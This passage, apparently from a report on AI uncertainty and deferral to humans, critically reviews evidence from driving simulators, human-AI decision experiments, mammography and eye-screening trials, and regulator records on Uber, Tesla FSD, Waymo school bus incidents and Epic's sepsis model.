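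A planner can also account for uncertainty that comes from limited training data. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos et al., 2020) describes an early example, which uses an ensemble of networks trained on the routes of expert drivers. Each network rates how likely an expert would be to take a proposed route. The ratings tend to agree in familiar scenes and diverge in unfamiliar ones, such as a roundabout when the training data contained none.

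The planner can then choose the route whose lowest rating is highest. Suppose three networks rate one route 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, and another 6, 6 and 5. The first has the higher average, but the planner takes the second because its lowest rating is 5 rather than 1. In another version, the system requests help from an expert driver when the networks' ratings differ widely, and learns from the answer. Both versions fail if all the networks have learned the same mistake.

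### Asking for help only when the answer could change the route

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, proposed a stricter condition for asking. A car may be very unsure about a distant object that has no effect on its route, and only slightly unsure about one at the edge of its lane. They argue that only uncertainty that could change the driving decision should trigger slower reasoning. Their system, SIGMA, has a fast planner in the car and a large vision-language model in the cloud, and it works as follows:

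1. The car's detector marks objects with a confidence below 0.8 as possibly unknown. It also estimates how uncertain each object's position is.
2. The system plans a route through a cautious version of the scene, in which obstacles are enlarged, and through many plausible versions with the objects in slightly different places.
3. It calculates the expected planning gain, which is the average of (cost of the cautious plan − cost of the plausible plan) / cost of the cautious plan. Costs rise with detours and with strong or abrupt steering and acceleration.
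4. It subtracts charges for using the cloud and for the delay. The car sends a request only if the remainder exceeds a threshold and the answer should arrive before the car reaches the obstacle.
5. The cloud model recommends keeping the lane or moving left or right. The planner in the car follows this advice only if it leads to a feasible route.

For example, suppose the cautious plan has a cost of 100. If an object near the lane gives four equally likely scenes with costs of 100, 100, 60 and 60, the average cost is 80 and the expected gain is 20%. If the object is distant and the cost is 100 in every scene, the gain is zero, however uncertain the object's position is.

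The formula doesn't fully capture whether an answer would change the decision. If one plausible scene lowers the cost by 40% and another, equally likely, raises it by 40%, the expected gain is zero, even though the car should act differently in the two scenes. Starting from a cautious scene makes this cancellation less common but does not rule it out. The simulated scenes also vary only the positions of objects, although the cloud model mainly helps by identifying them. None of the scenes include obstacles that the detector missed.

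Chen and colleagues tested SIGMA in CARLA, a driving simulator. They compared it with a car that used only its own planner and with one that consulted the cloud at fixed intervals. The table gives average times to reach the goal. For tests with zero to two unknown objects, the averages include only successful runs.

| Scene | Car's planner only | Fixed intervals | SIGMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four unknown objects, 6 m/s | 25.94 s | 24.09 s | 22.35 s |
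| No unknown objects, 3 m/s | 42.47 s | 42.31 s | 43.00 s |
| One unknown object, 3 m/s | 48.05 s | 44.02 s | 44.86 s |
| Two unknown objects, 3 m/s | 55.36 s | 47.60 s | 45.44 s |
| Crossroads with a moving unknown vehicle | Always failed | 23.40 s | 17.28 s |

In the first scene, SIGMA queried the cloud twice, while the fixed schedule queried it four times. Part of SIGMA's advantage there may come from timing. When Chen and colleagues changed the fixed interval from 5 to 5.5 seconds, the fixed schedule's average time fell to 23.53 seconds, which closed about a third of the gap with SIGMA. SIGMA was slightly slower than the fixed schedule when there were no unknown objects or only one.

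SIGMA completed nearly all its runs. Its success rate was over 6% higher than that of the second-best method, a difference of about two runs out of the 30 in each setting. At the crossroads, it cut travel time by 26% because it overtook a slow vehicle that the fixed-schedule car kept following. This gain in efficiency is little evidence of how likely it is to collide.

Chen and colleagues did not compare SIGMA with a car that queries the cloud whenever its perception is uncertain, although they criticize this approach. A fair test would allow both cars the same number of requests. The results show that well-timed requests can be better than evenly spaced ones, but the main argument, though plausible, has not been tested.

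The simulated cloud model also had an advantage because its detector had trained on all 49 object types in the test environment, including the 11 unknown to the car. On the road, an object that is new to the car may also be new to the cloud model. On the test images, the screening in step 1 marked only 61% of the unknown objects that the car detected, and it wrongly marked 11% of the known ones.

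### Staged hazards and missing data from the road

SIGMA's driving tests are closed-loop, meaning the car's actions affect what happens next. The perception and fusion tests use recorded data, so the recording continues unchanged even if the system would have braked. These tests can measure whether the system flagged a chair, but not whether the car would have stopped in time or whether a false alarm would have caused a crash. Simulators can show both if their images and road users are realistic enough, but few studies of uncertainty use them to do so.

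The choice of hazards is also limited, because people can safely place a bucket or a surfboard on a road but are less likely to stage a load falling from a lorry at speed. Benchmarks also concentrate unknown objects in a few sequences, so they can measure how many of these objects a system detects but not how often it would meet one in ordinary traffic. The ratio of false alarms to true ones depends on that frequency.

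Long, unselected records from operating fleets could supply that figure, especially if they included the uncertainty scores. Little such data is public, and investigations of companies such as Tesla and Waymo focus on incidents instead of ordinary hours. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than one hazard per 10,000 hours, a company would need about 30,000 hours without a miss, roughly what ten cars would accumulate in a year at eight hours a day. SIGMA's 30 runs with two unknown objects total less than 25 minutes.

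## Trials and experiments with the people who receive the flags

The medical replays assumed that doctors would make the same decisions as in the archive, but warnings can change how people work. People may ignore them, or check the model less carefully when no warning appears. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong, adds to both problems. Measuring these effects requires experiments with people.

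### Five ways to describe an AI's reliability

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026) advises hospitals on how to help physicians judge when to trust AI. According to the paper, stating a system's overall accuracy does not improve decisions, but showing how it did on similar past cases does, especially when the system is confident and wrong.

The evidence comes from a controlled experiment first described in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025). The 272 participants were American adults recruited online, not clinicians. They read short profiles and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year.

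Each participant judged 40 profiles for a bonus and learned after every answer whether it was right. One group worked without AI. The other four groups saw the answers of a model that was right on 32 of the 40 profiles, either alone or with one extra piece of information. The last two columns of the table are estimates from the published regression results for a participant of average age and practice score.

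| What participants saw | Average score | Followed the model when it was confident and wrong | Followed the model when it was doubtful and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | |
| The model's answer | 79.0% | 84% | 63% |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 88% | 70% |
| Answer and confidence score | 82.5% | 94% | 50% |
| Answer and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 91% | 48% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI, by 1.8 and 1.4 answers out of 40. Anyone who followed the model every time would have scored 80%. The group that saw accuracy on similar cases scored 2.5 points higher than the group that saw only the model's answer, but judging from the published standard errors, this difference could easily be due to chance.

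The figures also contradict Wang's claim about confident errors. Showing participants either confidence scores or accuracy on similar cases made them significantly more likely to follow the model when it was confident and wrong. Showing accuracy on similar cases did slightly less harm, but the difference was not significant.

This result was almost inevitable, because Behzad and colleagues chose profiles on which the two figures were either both above 80% or both below it. Both were high on four of the model's eight errors, so a participant who checked the record on similar cases saw a reassuring number. Testing whether past cases can expose a confident error would require profiles on which one figure is high and the other low.

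Most of the benefit came from the model's correct answers, since both displays roughly doubled the odds that a participant would accept one. Their effects on errors made with high confidence and errors made with low confidence nearly cancelled out. These results suggest that adding a confidence score would do little to help a hospital catch the model's mistakes.

Wang also notes that participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the system better, and suggests that people learn through experience when to trust it. That seems plausible, but these participants got immediate feedback on 50 profiles, including 10 for practice. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a scan showed cancer, or never find out.

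Other experiments have found small benefits from uncertainty displays, or none. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), people were much more accurate with a model's predictions than without them. Adding the model's uncertainty brought a smaller, barely significant gain (p = 0.049). It also improved the match between people's own confidence and their accuracy. But *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites earlier work that found no evidence that confidence scores improve decisions. It suggests that when people already believe a system is accurate, its confidence acts as a tiebreaker.

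### Clinicians who saw confidence scores and explanations

Doctors know more about scans than most people know about strangers' incomes, so they might be better at rejecting wrong advice. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarizes a review of 45 studies on this subject. Experienced clinicians may gain less from AI than beginners, although the studies disagree. Explanations can increase trust in recommendations, including wrong ones.

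In one of the larger experiments, 220 physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. According to the medical news site Healthcare in Europe, the advice came with either a box around the suspicious area or similar images from earlier cases as an explanation. When the advice was right, physicians were more accurate with the box, but they also trusted advice with a box more readily whether or not it was right. The researchers also varied the AI's stated confidence and found no significant effect on the physicians' own confidence or on how useful they thought the advice was.

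Similar images worked better in another experiment. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, had the AI retrieve labelled X-rays that resembled the patient's, so that clinicians could compare the images themselves. This raised accuracy, particularly for radiologists who were unsure of their answer. The method is closer to what Wang recommends than the income experiment was, because a doctor can see when a retrieved X-ray doesn't resemble the patient's but can't check a percentage that way.

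Language models add another difficulty because they can generate arguments for a wrong answer. In a study published in August 2026, ten readers consulted a language model on chest images from 100 patients, according to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that correct decisions were associated with high model confidence (odds ratio 3.82) and reader expertise (odds ratio 2.06). An odds ratio of 3.82 would raise a 60% success rate to 85%.

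This association doesn't show that readers made good use of the model's confidence, because a reader who always followed the model would show it too if the model was right more often when it was confident. Better-written reasons led readers to accept more right suggestions and more wrong ones, and expertise seemed to protect readers from accepting the wrong ones.

The public may be less protected against wrong AI diagnoses. In an experiment described by Digital Health Insights, these diagnoses reduced lay people's accuracy by 14.6% when they saw only the answer and by 21.1% when a language model explained it. Because of these differences, the results of the income experiment may not apply to physicians.

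Campagner et al. (2026) analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions, and found that AI's influence varied widely. Agreement with a model is a poor measure of that influence, because clinicians may have reached the same answer alone. Recording their answers before and after they see the model's advice shows whether they changed them.

There is less evidence on uncertainty maps, which shade the doubtful parts of a scan, than on simple confidence scores, but researchers want better tests of the scores too. One team found that its model raised emergency physicians' sensitivity for hip fractures from 84.3% to 95.6% and radiologists' from 93.7% to 97.2%. In AuntMinnie's *AI model on par with experts in finding femoral-neck fractures*, the team calls for studies of calibrated confidence displays in ordinary clinical work.

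### Readers who stay confident on hard scans

A deferred scan goes to a reader who may also be overconfident. Researchers from the University of Haifa, the Technion and the Rambam hospital tested this on bone X-rays, without any AI. Gueta (2026), in *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success*, an article for the Israeli news site Ynet, reports that 28 radiologists and 50 other clinicians, including orthopaedists and paediatricians, made 2,806 decisions about whether a bone had a tumour or was normal, based on a set of 48 X-rays of varying difficulty. On the hardest cases, about 37% of the answers were right, but the readers' confidence was still about 80%.

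Guessing between two possible answers would be right half the time, so the hard X-rays must have been misleading as well as unclear, for example because a tumour looked like normal bone. Getting more opinions could lower accuracy further. If three readers each had a 37% chance of being right and judged independently, the majority would be right only 31% of the time.

Such readers would also weaken the case for deferral, because under Chow's rule the confidence threshold for deferral falls as the reader's error rate rises. If readers are wrong 63% of the time, the model should defer only when its confidence is below 37%, even if a review costs nothing. A calibrated model that chooses between two answers is always at least 50% confident in its choice, so it should never defer to these readers.

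But a model may not be unsure about the X-rays that mislead people. The 37% would also partly reflect selection if the researchers had sorted the X-rays by how often readers got them wrong. Eyal Bercovich, one of the study's leaders, attributes the result to a human limitation rather than a lack of professionalism. Deferral is supposed to prompt doctors to order another test or ask a colleague, but a doctor who is 80% sure is less likely to do either.

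Results vary across studies. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, medical students were the most overconfident. Residents and board-certified dermatologists had similar success rates. Slow answers tended to be less confident and less accurate, so response time might help hospitals find doubtful human answers. According to MIT News, radiologists writing clinical reports tend to be overconfident when they use "very likely" and underconfident when they use "possibly".

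Caplin and colleagues found in an experiment that AI gave more help to less able people and, among people of equal ability, to those who judged their own accuracy well. Martin (2026) later reported in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* that these results hold for professional radiologists reading chest X-rays.

### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial tested AI in ordinary breast screening in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system gave each exam a cancer-risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the exams that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

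Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screenings, or within two years of a woman's last one. The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
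|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main aim was to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher with AI. It narrowly succeeded. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes this as a 12% reduction, but an increase of up to 18% would also fit the data.

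The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that radiologists found at screening. The published rates imply that they found about 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without it. Even if the number of interval cancers had not fallen, sensitivity with AI would have been about 78%, so most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. Some of these might never have caused harm. But sensitivity improved for invasive cancers and not for those confined to the milk ducts, so harmless cancers are less likely to explain the whole difference.

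AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* summarizes earlier results, which showed 44% less reading work for radiologists. Dropping one of two readings halves the work on an exam, so about 88% of the exams must have had a single reader.

MASAI is the best evidence that radiologists can work safely with AI when its scores determine how many of them read each exam. The trial assigned readers by cancer risk and did not test deferral by uncertainty. Two radiologists read any exam that the AI scored as almost certain to show cancer, although an uncertainty score would have marked it as an easy case. An exam from an unfamiliar machine could get a low risk score and only one reader, even if there was no good basis for the score.

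Risk and uncertainty can overlap. When nearly all exams have a low probability of cancer, a model is usually less sure about those with a higher probability. But risk and uncertainty clearly differed in the Dutch mammography replay, where cancer was about as common among the exams the model was certain about as among the rest.

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read each exam, while the replay left 38% of exams to the model alone. The MASAI results therefore don't show that radiologists can safely skip the exams on which the model is confident. Women in the AI group had both the risk score and the marks on suspicious areas, so the results also don't show how much each one helped.

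### Drivers who see the car's uncertainty

Drivers may have only a few seconds to respond to a warning. Helldin and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*, tested 59 drivers in a simulated automated car driving through snow. One group saw a continuous display of how well the car could still drive itself. These drivers took control faster than the control group when they had to, even though they had spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less.

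McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting trust calibration and the effective use of decision aids*, gave two groups of 15 instructor pilots an aid for handling ice on the aircraft. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other also saw its current confidence. Pilots who saw the current confidence had significantly fewer stalls in the simulator. This agrees with the income experiment, in which information about each case helped but overall accuracy did not.

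Snow and ice build up gradually, so a driver or pilot has time to notice a falling gauge, but an unknown object on the road gives much less warning. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that people took over in 2.7 seconds on average. In that time, a car travels 38 metres at 50 km/h and 90 metres at 120 km/h.

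The average takeover time is a poor basis for a safety limit, because some drivers take far longer. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to resume control when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and at 120 km/h the slowest would have covered more than 850 metres.

Gold and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, compared warnings 5 and 7 seconds before an obstacle. With 5 seconds, drivers decided sooner but generally responded worse. A driver who is holding the wheel again may not yet understand the traffic.

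A car travelling at 50 km/h that flags a strange object 50 metres ahead will reach it in 3.6 seconds. The average driver can take hold of the wheel in that time, but many drivers cannot, so the car has to brake by itself and can involve a person afterwards. A display of uncertainty is better suited to conditions that change over minutes, such as fog or a dirty camera. Remote assistants can help a car that has already stopped, although they make mistakes too, as one did in Austin.

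Frequent false alarms would weaken any of these warnings. Drivers in a simulator get a few requests in a short session and probably expect something to happen. A driver whose car raised several false alarms an hour for a year might respond very differently.

### Where experiments and replays disagree

Replays can overestimate how well people handle flagged cases. In the income experiment, half of the model's errors came with a low confidence score, so a replay would have passed those cases to someone working independently. The participants saw the model's answer along with the low score, and they still followed that answer about half the time. A replay that uses a doctor's archived decisions would miss this effect.

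Replays can also underestimate the benefit of AI. In the Dutch mammography replay, the number of cancers detected stayed almost the same, because the model could replace radiologists' decisions but not improve them. In MASAI, detection rose by 29%, perhaps because radiologists could look again at areas the AI had marked. The two studies used different systems and rules, so the difference can't be attributed to the study method alone. Still, a replay of archived decisions can't measure how much the AI's marks help radiologists find cancers.

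The information shown with a deferred case may matter as much as the choice of which cases to defer. Bondi and colleagues tested the effect of this information with wildlife photographs in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022). People judged deferred photographs more accurately when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. A hospital could test the same arrangement by telling radiologists that the model was unsure about a scan and withholding its answer until they have recorded their own.

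## What records of deployed systems show

Records of products in daily use include situations that nobody planned for, whereas researchers choose the cases for experiments and replays in advance. But most of these records exist because something went wrong.

US records on self-driving systems differ in how much they prove. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, can open a preliminary evaluation after a single news report. If its concerns remain, it moves to an engineering analysis, which may lead to a recall. Neither investigation is a finding that a vehicle is defective. In a recall report, the manufacturer describes the fault, so its existence is hard to dispute, but the manufacturer also chooses the wording. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of selected accidents but cannot order recalls.

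### The Tempe crash

On March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. After each switch, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it did not recognize in time that she was crossing the road.

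The switches were a sign of uncertainty, even if the software assigned high confidence to each new class. A planner could have slowed the car when an object ahead kept changing class. Instead, the software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact and then waited another second to respond, because Uber had built in a delay to avoid reacting to false alarms. The safety driver was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

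### Missing and late warnings in Tesla cars

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but a driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021, Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone. It also added software that detects when poor visibility degrades the cameras' view and warns the driver.

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's FSD software detects poor visibility and alerts the driver in time. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened engineering analysis EA26002 on March 18, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators had reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or it alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Drivers typically need a few seconds to take over, so an alert that late is of little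 use. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes with missing or late alerts, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

In those crashes, the object detector and the warning both failed. This can happen when a warning depends on the detector's own uncertainty scores, which Becker and colleagues found to be a poor indicator of image quality. NHTSA has asked Tesla how its software detects poor visibility, so it is too early to say whether this weakness caused the failures.

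Tesla began developing an update to the warning software on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, which is a weaker claim than that it would have prevented them. Nine crashes are too few for a reliable percentage. Even if they were a random sample of such crashes, which they are not, the share that the update might affect could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

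The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002 in its first stage. The estimate includes all cars equipped with FSD, whether or not a warning has failed in them. NHTSA is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

The investigation was still collecting evidence in July, when NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until August 12 to answer 24 questions. Among other things, NHTSA asked for:

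- the confidence threshold that triggers each alert
- the time from when an obstruction comes into view until the software detects it, and from detection until the alert
- the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses
- any increase in misses after Tesla reduced false braking in poor visibility
- the miles that Tesla cars drive each month with and without FSD

NHTSA could use these figures to calculate how often the software fails to detect poor visibility and how many more false alarms a lower threshold would cause. It can't calculate either from the crash reports alone.

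In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. In the letter, NHTSA asks what tests supported these changes, since a driver who is looking away can hear a chime but may not see a yellow message. It also asks about Tesla's public statements, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Drivers who believe this have less reason to take over when the alert appears.

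Tesla said in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting", a new way of processing camera data, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. When NHTSA closed the first stage of its inquiry in March 2026, it did not know which cars had the updated system.

### A correct question and a wrong answer

Waymo's robotaxis, which have no driver to warn, can send questions to a remote assistant. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, in which the assistant gave a wrong answer.

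At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, in clear weather, a school bus stopped to pick up students on a road with two lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an assistant in Novi, Michigan, who answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Four other vehicles passed the bus before the Waymo car did and one passed after it, and there were no crashes.

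Deferral worked as its designers intend until the assistant answered. The car stopped and sent a question about the relevant fact. But the wording combined two questions, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and its preliminary report does not describe what the assistant could see.

A system that allows for mistakes by its assistants would combine an assistant's answer with its own estimate. Suppose the car's software had estimated a 90% chance that the signals were active, and assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a "No" would lower the chance only to 32%, which is far too high to drive past children. The car could have waited or asked a second assistant. If the software's estimate had been 50%, the same answer would have lowered it to 5%. The NTSB's report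 does not include the software's actual estimate, so it is unclear whether the answer overrode good evidence from the car or the car had little evidence.

NHTSA had asked Waymo about this arrangement before the incident, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, dated December 3, 2025. The agency told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistants around school buses and the criteria they or the software use to decide that a car may proceed. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that a Senate investigation has since raised wider concerns about remote assistance at self-driving companies.

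Assistants can also receive too many requests at once. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, these requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m. Assistants took longer to answer, and the cars waited for their replies.

A small overload can cause long delays. Suppose a team can answer 200 requests a minute from cars, and 250 arrive. The backlog grows by 50 a minute, so after half an hour 1,500 cars are waiting and a new request waits seven and a half minutes. Studies that replay recorded cases to test deferral to people usually assume a steady share of difficult cases, but a power cut, a snowstorm or a faulty scanner makes many cases uncertain at once.

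### Waymo's school bus recall

An earlier series of school bus violations had a different cause. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on October 17, 2025, after a news report from Atlanta. A Waymo car had approached a stopped bus from a side street, paused, and driven around the front of the bus, close to students getting off.

Waymo explained the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Its software is designed to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then drove on because the software wrongly inferred that they might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo knew of 12 citations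 between September 25 and November 14, and of no collisions.

Perception benchmarks can't reveal this kind of error between stages. A car may detect the bus, the lights and the stop arm and still drive on because its software wrongly predicts what the bus will do. Waymo did not report how much confidence the software assigned to that prediction. If the confidence was high, no threshold would have stopped the car, and if it was low, the planner acted on the prediction anyway.

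A better decision rule could have prevented the violations even without a better prediction. Suppose the loss from holding up a bus is 1 and the loss from wrongly passing one is 200. The car should then move only if the chance that passing is wrong is below 0.5%, so even 99% confidence that it is blocking the bus would not be enough. Waymo's fix changed the rule in this direction, so the software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus with active signals. Waymo installed the fix on all affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, along with other changes to how they behave around school buses.

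Other Waymo recalls also involve cars that reacted at first and then carried on. In a recall earlier in 2026, NHTSA warned that the cars could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. As a temporary fix, Waymo restricted operation in bad weather and updated its maps. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that on November 30 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and others had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. A test that checks only whether a system notices a hazard would count some of these failures as successes.

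### Whether the school bus fix worked

Reports of violations continued after Waymo's update. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations by late November 2025. At that time, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether Waymo would stop driving while students were travelling, as the district had requested. The district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That count included the January 12 incident, in which the remote assistant's answer played a part. The recall report does not mention the answer's role.

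On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its evaluation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query is not a finding that the fix failed. It covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). NHTSA stated that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix on November 17, 2025.

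Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Bot Mutiny could not check this statement, and notes that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

The published counts measure different things. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, adds six violations recorded by Atlanta's public schools.

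| Source of the count | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's recall report | 12 | Citations that Waymo linked to the fault, September 25 to November 14, 2025 |
| Austin school district | 19 | Documented violations up to late November 2025 |
| Austin school district | 24 | Violations up to mid-January 2026 |
| Atlanta public schools | 6 | Recorded violations |
| NHTSA's recall query | 8 | Citations from the Austin district |

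NHTSA's statement and Waymo's reply can both be true. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and the period after the fix was much longer. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next six months of school, 60% of the incidents would have happened after the fix, even though the monthly number fell from 10 to 5. If Waymo's cars also drove more miles per month after the fix, the rate per mile would have fallen further.

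Waymo's figure is also limited because the months since March include the summer holidays, and because a car gets a citation only if somebody records and pursues the violation. The bus in the January incident had cameras on its stop arms, but buses elsewhere may not.

### Eye screening that rejects poor photographs

Eye screening has long used automatic deferral. Software that looks for diabetic retinopathy can reject a photograph that is too dark or blurred instead of grading it, since poor images can cause false alarms. When Kanagasingam and colleagues (2018) tested a screening system with 193 patients at an Australian primary care practice, it marked 17 for referral, but only 2 had disease that required referral. Dirty lenses and reflections contributed to many of the 15 false alarms.

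*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes the use of Google's software in 11 clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, the software rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs, or 21%. Most of the clinics had no room they could darken properly, so patients' pupils stayed small and the photographs came out dark.

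The share of patients with a rejected image may have been higher than the 21% of images rejected. With one photograph of each eye, it would be 38% if rejections were independent, and 21% if a patient's two images were always accepted or rejected together.

The software rejected photographs for poor image quality regardless of the model's confidence in its diagnosis, so even a slight blur could lead to a rejection. Nurses were frustrated because they could read some of the rejected images themselves. Under the original plan, patients with rejected images, some of whom had healthy eyes, would be referred to a specialist at another clinic, which could mean a long journey and a missed day of work.

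The researchers responded by changing what happened after the software rejected a patient's photographs. An eye specialist would review them together with the patient's medical records, and only some patients would need to travel. This made deferral less of a burden, and the software's threshold could stay the same. A replay that scores only the accepted photographs would have shown neither the problem nor the benefit of this change.

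Later data from Thailand are more encouraging about accuracy. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. For sight-threatening disease, the software's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists who graded the same photographs, and specificity was about 95% for both. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, but this figure combines suspected disease, poor eyesight and photographs that the software could not grade, so it does not show how much work the ungradable photographs caused.

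### The Epic sepsis score

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is easier to treat when doctors recognize it early. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic patient records, developed a sepsis model that runs in its software and repeatedly calculates each hospital patient's risk. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before independent researchers had published a large test of it. Its score estimates the patient's risk, not how uncertain that estimate is. Still, staff can act on the score sensibly only if it is reliable for their own patients.

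In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported, and its calibration was poor.

At the study's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%, but only 843 of these involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, about two thirds of the total. Doctors had already recognized many of the 843. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 flagged stays. Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the model before they use it. That might improve the threshold, but changing the threshold does not change the AUC.

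A later study of about 77,000 stays at the same hospital (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) suggests why early warning was difficult. The model performed well on all its predictions during a stay, including those made after sepsis had developed. On predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for suspected sepsis, its ranking of patients was close to chance. The model was apparently picking up signs of the doctors' suspicion, such as the tests and treatments they had ordered. This is a shortcut, like the chest tubes in X-rays, and it produces high risk scores when doctors already suspect sepsis and least need a warning.

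In 2022, Epic revised its sepsis model, changing the definition of when sepsis begins, and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. Local training addresses differences between hospitals in patients and record-keeping, but it can't by itself remove a shortcut that also exists in the local records. The Michigan results apply to the first version, so hospitals need separate tests of the revised one.

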